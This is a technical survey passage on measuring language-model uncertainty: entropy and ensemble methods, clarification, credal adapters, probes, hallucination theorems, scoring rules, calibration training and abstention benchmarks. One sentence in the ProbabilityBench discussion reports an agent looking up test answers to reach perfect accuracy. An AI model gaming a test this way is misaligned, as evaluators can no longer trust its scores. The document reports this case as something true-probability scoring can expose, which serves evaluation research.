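Token probabilities seem to add little once a system has ten samples. McCabe and colleagues estimated the distribution over meanings from sample counts and from token probabilities, and the KL divergence between the two was nearly always well below 0.01 nats. Probabilities helped mainly when a very rare meaning had been sampled by chance. Someone who can see only a model's text can therefore use counts with little loss of accuracy.

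A system can generate ten independent answers in parallel, so the user waits little longer than for one, although the operator pays for all ten. Adaptive sampling saves computation but makes the user wait longer, because the system must check each answer before deciding whether to draw another. If a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, each extra sample repeats that reasoning too. The system can avoid this by reusing the same reasoning, but then the samples no longer show whether different reasoning would have led to a different answer.

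## The view that a score must measure ignorance alone

Better sampling and grouping make semantic entropy a more accurate measure of how widely a model's answers spread. Some researchers object that total spread is the wrong quantity, because answers may also vary when a model has learned that several are right. Suppose a model answers the *Frozen* question with Elsa half the time and Anna the other half, and the sotorasib question with KRAS G12C half the time and KRAS G12D the other half. Its semantic entropy is 0.69 nats on both questions, so no entropy threshold can separate them, even though all its *Frozen* answers are right and half its sotorasib answers are wrong. Researchers usually test uncertainty scores on questions with one right answer, and Tomov and colleagues found that existing scores do worse when there are several.

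On this view, a score should measure only epistemic uncertainty. A deployed system doesn't have the true distribution, so the methods estimate this uncertainty indirectly, by changing something such as the model's parameters or the wording of the question and measuring how much the answers change.

### Disagreement among models

The oldest approach is Bayesian. Training data rarely single out one setting of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian neural network therefore keeps a probability distribution over many settings. A deep ensemble approximates this distribution by training several copies of a network from different random starting points. For a given question, the mutual information between the answer and the parameters θ is

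I(answer; θ) = H(average prediction) − average H(each member's prediction)

The first term on the right is total uncertainty and the second is the aleatoric part, so their difference, the mutual information, should be epistemic. It is zero if every member gives Elsa 0.5 and Anna 0.5. If half the members give KRAS G12C a probability of 0.95 and the other half give KRAS G12D a probability of 0.95, the average prediction is also an even split, but the mutual information is 0.49 nats.

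*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains why this difference should isolate ignorance. Training pushes each ensemble member towards the true distribution. If all the members reach it, they agree, and the entropy that remains is the entropy of the true distribution. If training falls short, members that started from different points should go wrong in different ways. This last step is an assumption, because members that learned the same mistake from the same text would also agree, and the mutual information would be zero.

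Ensembles and Bayesian networks are hard to apply to large models. A five-member ensemble takes five training runs, and each question then has to go through five models. Bayesian networks require substantial changes to the training procedure. Hou and colleagues tried a method that takes less computation, keeping one model, gpt-3.5-turbo (2023), and varying the solved examples in its prompt. They tested it on AmbigQA, using questions that annotators had marked as ambiguous or clear. The estimated aleatoric part averaged 0.13 for both groups, although it should have been much larger for the ambiguous questions.

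Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, use less computation to vary a trained network's weights by changing them along only the few directions that most affect its training loss. But they tested the method on two regression problems and a molecule generator with 1.6 million weights, and Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, notes that nobody has yet shown the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

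### Asking again with an earlier answer in the prompt

In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Yadkori, Kuzborskij, György and Szepesvári (2024) measure ignorance using only one model. They insert one of the model's own answers into the prompt and ask the question again. Someone who already knows the princesses in *Frozen* learns nothing from hearing that a previous answer was "Elsa", so the probabilities of their next answer should stay the same. If a model's probabilities shift towards the inserted answer, it had not learned the true distribution.

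Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, set out the procedure, which they adapted to computer programs:

1. Sample several answers to the question and record their probabilities.
2. Append each answer to the prompt in turn, ask again, and record the probabilities of the new answers.
3. Group the answers by meaning, add up the probabilities in each group and rescale them to sum to one. This gives q(a), the probability that the first answer is a, and q(b | a), the probability that b follows a.
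4. Multiply the two to get the probability of each pair, q(a, b), and compare it with the probability the pair would have if the second answer did not depend on the first.

The score is the mutual information between the two answers:

I = Σ q(a, b) ln [q(a, b) / (q(a) q₂(b))]

Here q₂(b) is the probability that the second answer is b, averaged over the possible first answers. An implementation can add small constants to the top and bottom of the fraction to avoid dividing by zero. The original version grouped answers by how many words they shared, whereas semantic entropy uses an entailment check.

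The table shows results for a question with two equally likely answers, Elsa and Anna. In the first column of results, the second answer given is independent of the first. In the next, it repeats the first with probability 0.8, and in the last, it always repeats the first.

| | Independent | Repeats 80% of the time | Always repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa, then Elsa | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Elsa, then Anna | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
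| Anna, then Elsa | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Anna, then Anna | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The independent case gives zero because each pair has the probability expected under independence, 0.5 × 0.5. When the model always copies, each pair that occurs has twice that probability, so the score is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The semantic entropy of the first answers is 0.69 nats in all three cases.

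Yadkori and colleagues prove that this score is a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty, provided that true answers are independent of one another. Under that assumption, the true probability of a pair is p(a) p(b), and the KL divergence of the model's pairs from the true pairs splits into three parts:

KL(q ‖ p) for pairs = I + KL(q ‖ p) for the first answer + KL(q₂ ‖ p) for the second

The last two parts are never negative, so the total is at least I. (The model's distribution comes first here; Tomov and colleagues put the true one first.) A score of 0.69 therefore means that the model's distribution is wrong by at least 0.69 nats, whatever the right answers are.

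A low score shows much less than a high one. A model that names KRAS G12D every time scores zero, because its second answer cannot depend on a first answer that never varies. A model that guesses at random each time, regardless of what the prompt contains, also scores zero. The bound holds in both cases but doesn't measure how far the model is from the truth.

The independence assumption can also fail. If the prompt reads like a request for a different answer, a well-informed model will reply "Anna" after "Elsa" and "Elsa" after "Anna". Its second answer then depends completely on its first, and the model scores 0.69 nats, the same as a model that always copies. Underspecified questions cause a similar problem. "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could be about teams or players. An earlier answer of "the New York Yankees" suggests that the question is about teams, which should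 change the next answer.

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) apply the same logic during training. They train a model on pairs of independent true answers, show it the first while it predicts the second, and measure how much it "cheats" by using the first. Seeing the first answer can improve the prediction only if the model has not fully learned the distribution of answers. They prove that a model that cheats whenever it helps can give valid confidence intervals for the true probabilities. Iterative prompting has no such guarantee, because the model has not been trained to use the earlier answer whenever it would help. But the trained version needs two independent answers to the same question, which are rare in ordinary text, and its experiments used images, synthetic language and navigation tasks.

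Sharma and David compared the mutual information score with semantic entropy on programming problems, using five sampled programs per problem. They counted two programs as equivalent if a tool that reasons about all possible inputs found no input on which they differed. For GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (2023), the correlation between uncertainty and the share of tests passed was −0.56 for semantic entropy and −0.22 for mutual information on easy problems, and −0.52 and −0.24 on medium problems. Sharma and David suggest that mutual information offered little benefit because the problems were unambiguous. Each problem specifies one correct behaviour, so all disagreement among the programs reflects the model's limitations. Semantic entropy counts all of that disagreement, whereas mutual information counts only the part that appears as dependence between successive answers.

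### Rewording the question

Clarification ensembling, which Hou and colleagues developed, varies the question instead of the model. A language model first writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might specify the United States and another France. The answering model then responds to each clarified version several times, and the entropy of all the answers splits in two:

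H(average prediction) = I(answer; clarification) + average H(answer, given a clarification)

This has the same form as the formula for a model ensemble, but the two terms swap roles. Disagreement between clarifications measures ambiguity, which Hou and colleagues count as aleatoric, and the spread that remains after clarification measures ignorance. Suppose there are two equally likely clarifications, and the model is certain of a different answer under each. The total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, all of it ambiguity. If the model instead splits evenly between the same two answers under both clarifications, the total is still 0.69 nats, but all of it is ignorance.

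Hou and colleagues tested how well the ambiguity term separated ambiguous questions from clear ones. On 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-4 writing the clarifications for gpt-3.5-turbo, its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. The AUROC rose to 0.90 with the dataset's own clarifications, so much of the remaining error came from the clarifications GPT-4 wrote. The team also used total uncertainty to detect wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.72 on Google search questions (0.64 for semantic entropy) and 0.90 on school arithmetic (0.88 for semantic entropy).

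They did not test the ignorance term by itself as a detector of errors, although it is the term that matters most on this view. They acknowledge that it departs from the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty and that it depends on ambiguity being the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. The *Frozen* question breaks that condition because it is clearly worded but has two right answers. A faithful clarification would leave it unchanged, so an even split between Elsa and Anna would count entirely as ignorance.

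*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) objects to the labels. Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, yet Hou and colleagues suggest reducing it by asking the user what they meant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues would call any uncertainty epistemic if an available experiment could reduce it, whether the experiment changes the model's weights or adds a clarification. In both cases, the mutual information is the expected reduction in entropy. Their definition makes the two formulas consistent, but "epistemic" then no longer refers only to what the model has failed to learn.

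The split also depends on what counts as a clarification. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) require that a clarification have exactly one answer and that this answer be correct for the original question. They treat clarifications with the same answer as equivalent. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has a single answer, but it is wrong for the original question. Including such a clarification in an ensemble would make the question look more ambiguous than it is. A clarification that didn't specify the film would leave some of the ambiguity in the ignorance term.

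Tang and colleagues also argue that ambiguity depends on the model. A question may have two valid answers, but if a model has learned only one of them, the question is not ambiguous for that model. This matters for clarification ensembling, where a stronger model often writes the clarifications. To find the answers a particular model can give, they ask it to list candidates, write a clarification for each, and answer each clarified question repeatedly. They keep a candidate only if the model reliably gives that answer. On trivia questions and database queries, this method recovered the set of answers more accurately than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

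### The spectral version

Clarification ensembling still sorts answers into hard groups. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, keep the clarifications but replace ordinary entropy with von Neumann entropy, the measure behind kernel language entropy. The similarities in its matrix now come from numerical representations of the sentences, not from an entailment classifier. Writing V for this entropy, the split is

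V(all answers) = average V(answers to one clarification) + ambiguity

The first term on the right estimates ignorance, and the remainder is the ambiguity. The ambiguity cannot be negative because von Neumann entropy is concave, which means the entropy of a mixture of distributions is never less than their average entropy. Walha and colleagues show that the same split works for any concave measure of uncertainty.

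In the World Series example, the clarification about teams always yields the Yankees and the one about players always Yogi Berra. The entropy within each clarification is zero, so all the uncertainty is ambiguity. If the two answers had a similarity of 0.2, the eigenvalues of the full matrix would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the ambiguity would be 0.67 nats.

The table gives AUROC figures for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model from December 2024. In the ambiguity columns, the AUROC is the probability that an ambiguous question scores higher than a clear one. AmbigInst is Hou and colleagues' synthetic set of ambiguous and clear instructions. For the two clarification methods, the ambiguity columns use the ambiguity term and the error columns use the total.

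| Score | Ambiguity, AmbigQA | Ambiguity, AmbigInst | Errors, trivia | Errors, Google searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Clarification ensembling | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Spectral method | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

With the larger LLaMA 4 Maverick (April 2025), the spectral method's lead over clarification ensembling nearly disappeared on AmbigQA (0.604 against 0.595) but remained wide on AmbigInst (0.86 against 0.70).

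Like Hou and colleagues, Walha and colleagues did not test the ignorance term alone. They detected errors best with total uncertainty, which proponents of this view reject. The clarification methods also had more resources than semantic entropy. They used up to ten clarifications with ten answers each, compared with ten answers in total, and GPT-4o, a stronger model than Phi-4, wrote the clarifications.

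### Keeping the range of probabilities

Credal models return to the idea of an ensemble but do not average its members. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, reduce the training cost with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. They fine-tune five adapters on versions of the same data with different settings. Each answer then has a lower probability, the smallest that any adapter gives it, and an upper probability, the largest. The system commits to answer a only if

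lower(a) > upper(b) for every other answer b

Otherwise it returns every answer whose upper probability is at least as high as the best lower probability. If four adapters give Paris 0.9, while the fifth gives it 0.4 and Lyon 0.5, the average probability of Paris is 0.8. But its lower probability is 0.4 and Lyon's upper probability is 0.5, so the system returns both cities. If all five adapters give Elsa 0.5 and Anna 0.5, the system also returns both names, but each name's lower and upper probabilities are equal. The gap between an answer's lower and upper probabilities therefore shows how much the adapters disagree, regardless of how many answers the system returns.

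For longer answers, the system searches for probable completions, groups them by meaning and adds up each adapter's probabilities within a group. It cannot list every completion, so it adds each adapter's leftover probability to that adapter's total for every meaning before taking the upper bound. This makes the system more cautious when the search has missed a lot of the probability.

Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on three 2024 models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were correct. On CoQA, which asks questions about a supplied passage, they committed to an answer 31% to 48% of the time, and 4% to 8% of the time when the researchers replaced the passage with a wrong one.

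The study also compared mutual information with total entropy, both computed from the same averaged adapters. For Gemma, mutual information was worse at detecting the model's own errors on all five datasets, with an AUROC 0.06 to 0.08 lower on the three with open-ended answers. It was better at detecting a replaced passage or question on four of the five, but by at most 0.04. These datasets mostly have one accepted answer per question, so they can show little of the benefit of removing aleatoric uncertainty.

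The credal risk score is one minus the lower probability of the chosen answer. It detected errors better than total entropy on the three open-ended datasets and about as well on the other two, but it does not measure ignorance alone. When each of the five adapters gives Elsa and Anna a probability of 0.5 each, the score is 0.5 even though their predictions are identical.

Five adapters also cover only a small part of the range of models that the training data would support. Adding more would widen the gap between the lower and upper probabilities, but each would require another pass through the model. All the adapters share the same original weights, so a mistake the base model learned before fine-tuning can survive in every one, and the system may then commit to it.

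## The view that models must learn from labelled outcomes when they are right

Repeated sampling and credal models can both miss an error that a language model makes consistently, so some researchers start from checked answers. A program trained on a model's past answers, each labelled right or wrong, can learn what sets the right ones apart and could in principle learn to flag a misconception that the model repeats every time. Developers can also use checked answers to train the model itself, so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

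### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried several versions of this idea on Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. In the simplest version, which needs no training, they sampled an answer, put it back into the prompt as a "proposed answer" and asked the model to choose between (A) True and (B) False. The probability the model gives to (A) is P(True), the score that Farquhar and colleagues later compared with semantic entropy.

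Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty solved examples made it reasonably well calibrated, but those examples are checked answers, so this version still uses a few labels. Performance also improved when the prompt listed five of the model's own samples as "brainstormed ideas". If the question asks for the third US president, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each, and the model then judges whether the proposed answer, James Monroe, is right. The list helped more on short answers than on long ones such as programs.

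The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered accuracy and calibration. Models that Anthropic had fine-tuned on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tasks.

### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled thirty answers to each trivia question and checked them. If twenty were right and ten wrong, the training data contained the question twenty times with the label "I know" and ten times with the label "I don't know". The prediction that minimizes cross-entropy on those thirty copies is 20/30, or 0.67. They added an output layer to make the prediction at the last token of the question,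 and trained it together with the rest of the network.

The 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when the prompt also included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

P(IK) predicts whether a model will answer correctly, which can differ from whether it knows the answer. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three-quarters of the time when asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. P(IK) might also reflect how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability but different training data, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The effect was small, so much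 of what P(IK) measures is probably general difficulty.

### How a correctness probe works

A correctness probe leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its internal activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing text. A developer builds one as follows:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers and save the activations h at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the answer.
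2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Fit one weight per activation, plus a constant b, so that σ(w·h + b) predicts the mark. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.
4. For each new answer, apply the same formula to the activations, which the model has to compute anyway.

Two activations are enough to show a training step, although a real probe uses thousands. With weights of 2 and −1, activations of 0.9 and 0.3 and no constant, the sum is 1.5 and the predicted probability of being right is 0.82. If the answer was wrong, training multiplies the activations by 0.82 and by a learning rate, then subtracts the result from the weights. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction for the same activations falls to 0.76. After many such steps, the probe gives low probabilities to activations that resemble those from past wrong answers.

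A probe takes almost no compute to run, but it needs access to the activations and a set of labelled answers from the same model. It also works only if a weighted sum of the activations is enough to separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (2024) that answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several passages. The probe's AUROC was only 0.55. A second full Qwen model, fine-tuned on the same labelled answers, reached 0.66, so the weighted sum missed some of the available signal.

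Yet the probe looked fairly well calibrated. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence groups, was 0.10. The language model was right 63% of the time, and a classifier that learns little more than this average will look well calibrated because it assigns a confidence near 63% to every answer.

### Why pretraining leads to false statements

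Better training text would not remove the need to teach models from labelled outcomes. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model whose probabilities match its training text will state some falsehoods, even if the text contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to prompts and to answers such as "I don't know".

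The 2025 argument compares two tasks. Suppose all plausible statements divide into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and the training text contains only valid ones. The first task is to generate statements. The other is to classify them, given a mixture that is half training text and half errors drawn at random from E. Any language model can serve as the classifier by accepting a statement when its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The two error rates then satisfy

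generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures a weak kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the text.

The factor of two arises because the mixture halves the weight of both errors and valid statements. An error that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/|E| of being generated, but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the mixture. Valid statements that the classifier rejects appear in the mixture at half their frequency in the text. If δ is small, the model must give rejected statements about as much total probability as the text does. Rejected valid statements can receive at most |V|/|E| of this probability, because none has a probability above 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

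For a birthday that never appeared in training, one date is valid and 364 are errors, leaving out "I don't know" for now. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the mixture. Since δ is zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

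If the model always replies "I don't know", it makes no errors. But the text in this example always gives a date, so the model assigns all its probability to a reply that never occurs there. δ is then 1, and the bound falls below zero. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy on the text, which discourages this reply. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of this loss when all accepted statements become slightly more or less probable together. If δ is not zero, such a change would reduce the loss, and a flexible model should learn to make it.

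The theorem covers a model fitted to text, and later training can move the model's probabilities away from the text's. In Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (November 2026), Vempala calls hallucinations inevitable because models "are calibrated to a limited dataset". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says it is a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. Both statements can be true if Vempala means pretrained models and OpenAI means the finished product.

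### Facts that appear only once

The bound predicts more errors when the training text leaves out more facts. The Good–Turing method, which McCabe and colleagues used to estimate unseen meanings, can estimate how much is missing from the facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday mentions in the text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, then about 20% of further mentions would concern people the text has not covered. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

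For facts that follow no pattern, the exact lower bound on the error rate is the share seen once minus three corrections: δ, 2/|E| (0.005 for dates), and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the last correction is 0.12, so a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With a billion, the correction falls to 0.005 and the guaranteed minimum rises to about 19%. Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm whose error rate is close to the share seen once, so the bound for such facts cannot be made much stronger.

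The proofs assume that the learner has no way to favour the true answer to an unseen question. *Innovation* (2026), which adds further lower bounds, describes the 2023 theorem as resting on a weaker version of this assumption, in which some unseen statements are likelier to be true than others, but only by a limited factor. Birthdays fit this assumption well. Capitals appear so often in text that the bound is zero for them, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear many times, yet models have often invented them. The theorem does not explain this, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a catalogue.

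Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested empirically how hallucination relates to facts seen once and to miscalibration. The coefficients varied with the kind of model, its size and the data, so Miao and Kearns rely only on the qualitative pattern. The bound is therefore better for identifying which facts a model will get wrong than for predicting a particular system's error rate.

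### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. That benchmark, WildBench, might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing factual errors.

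The paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, answered 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L and abstaining earns 0, a model with probability p of being right expects

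p − (1 − p)L

from answering. This is positive when p is above L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence t, the penalty must be

L = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points if the model has an 80% chance of being right, and 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points if it has a 70% chance. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1 and 9 points. An equivalent scheme gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

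Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring affects whether a simple safeguard is worth using. The model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. The table shows the results for four models, queried in February 2026. The first number in each pair is without the safeguard and the second is with it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
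|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who judges the models by accuracy would reject the safeguard for all of them, while one who applies the stated penalty would adopt it for all of them. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough: at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than never answering.

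The experiment shows that the scoring changes which system looks better. No model was trained on such scores, so the experiment does not show how far they would reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and a model that abstains well when the prompt states the penalty may still have to guess what an ordinary user would want.

### Why a proper score rewards honest probabilities

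A penalty at one threshold shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below that threshold. To get a probability from a model, a developer can use a proper scoring rule, which gives the lowest expected penalty to a forecaster who reports the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

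For a model that is right 60% of the time, the expected penalty is

0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q²

Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the penalty is the squared difference between its stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Stating 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24. Stating 100% gives a penalty of 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, or 0.40 on average. In general, if the true probability is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q = p. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so exaggerating would lower it.

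The logarithmic score is the surprise of the outcome. If a model assigns probability q to its answer being right, the score is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and its expected value is the cross-entropy. If the model is right 60% of the time, a confidence of 60% gives an expected score equal to the entropy, 0.67 nats. A confidence of 90% raises the expected score to 0.98 nats, and the difference of 0.31 is the KL divergence. A confidence of 100% makes the expected score infinite.

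On real questions, an evaluator sees only a model's total penalty, but the artificial cases in ProbabilityBench show how much of it the model could have avoided. Each case has a set of hidden factors and a fixed rule that determines the outcome. A memo reveals only some of the factors, and summing over the possibilities for the rest gives the exact probability of the outcome. One memo describes a theoretical paper with a 0.86 chance of acceptance. A model that predicts 0.95 has an expected logarithmic penalty of 0.46 nats, but 0.40 of this is entropy that no reader of the memo could avoid.

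Dai and colleagues also used the exact probabilities to check the evaluation methods. One common test, which looks for calibration errors within subgroups of cases, reported errors on finite samples even when they gave it the true probabilities. Known probabilities also help expose cheating. An agent that looks up the test answers can reach perfect accuracy, but when the researchers scored the same predictions against the true probabilities, their average score fell below the best achievable from the memos.

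### Adding the score to the training reward

Many developers train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, by giving a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like an accuracy benchmark, this reward favours guessing. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtract the Brier score from the reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

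where "correct" is 1 or 0. For an answer with probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p². This is 0.36 for an answer that is right 60% of the time and 0.64 for one that is right 80% of the time, so the model still gains by choosing the likelier answer.

With the logarithmic score, a model could get a higher reward by giving a wrong answer. If it has a 60% chance of being right and reports 60% confidence, its expected reward is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with 0% confidence, would get zero. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for proper scores with a limited range, such as the Brier score.

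Training on Damani and colleagues' reward also prepares a model for every error penalty at once, because the reward is a rescaled average of scores across those penalties. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, and the model answers whenever its confidence q is above t. Averaging its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, doubling the result and subtracting 1 gives the reward. At a confidence of 60%, a right answer averages 0.92 points and a wrong one 0.32, which become rewards of 0.84 and −0.36.

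Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing some of the relevant passages from two-thirds of them so that the model would often lack information. The table compares their method, RLCR, with ordinary training. The results on other subjects are averages over six datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other subjects: AUROC | Other subjects: calibration error |
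|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated, after ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Linear probe on that model | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate 7B classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence ranked its answers no better than chance. RLCR reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. But the answer's token probability, which takes no extra training, had a slightly higher AUROC on that dataset. RLCR mainly added calibration there, and it ranked answers better on the other subjects.

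In theory, the Brier term does not reduce accuracy, but later experiments found that it did. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. For a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on mathematics was 59.5% with the ordinary reward and 52.1% with RLCR. For Qwen3-8B (2025), accuracy was only 0.6 points lower with RLCR.

Their own method has the model state a second confidence within its reasoning. When the answer is right, training penalizes a gap between the two confidences. When the answer is wrong, it penalizes a high confidence stated in the reasoning. This reduced the loss of accuracy to 2.8 points for the Llama model and 0.5 for Qwen3-8B, and lowered calibration error further. However, the combined reward is no longer a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't guarantee honest probabilities. If both extra penalties had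 a weight of 1, a model that was right 60% of the time would earn the most reward by reporting about 48%. Smaller weights would shift the best report less, and a downward push may help models that start out overconfident.

### How often the strongest models err and abstain

The models in these training experiments are small. For frontier models, the best recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It tests models on factual questions about subjects including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%.

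In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly, and abstained or answered only partly on the remaining 9%. The table compares these results with earlier ones. The April figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and those from around September come from a later edition of the same page. The wrong and unanswered shares were calculated by subtraction.

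| Model | Date in 2026 | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | around September | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

Version 1.1 of the benchmark, introduced in October, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The improvement between the last two rows is therefore probably larger than it looks. Most of it came from answering more questions correctly. The share of questions the model declined to answer did not change.

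Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions that a model did not get right. Fable 5.2's rate was about 12 in 21, or 57%, so when it lacked the answer, it still gave a wrong one more often than not. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%. However, a low rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a model with under 2 billion parameters, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

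Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error. The same answers would give Fable 5.2 a score of 79 − 36 = 43 with a penalty of 3, and 79 − 108 = −29 with a penalty of 9, which is worse than answering nothing. The model might have abstained more if the prompt had stated these penalties.

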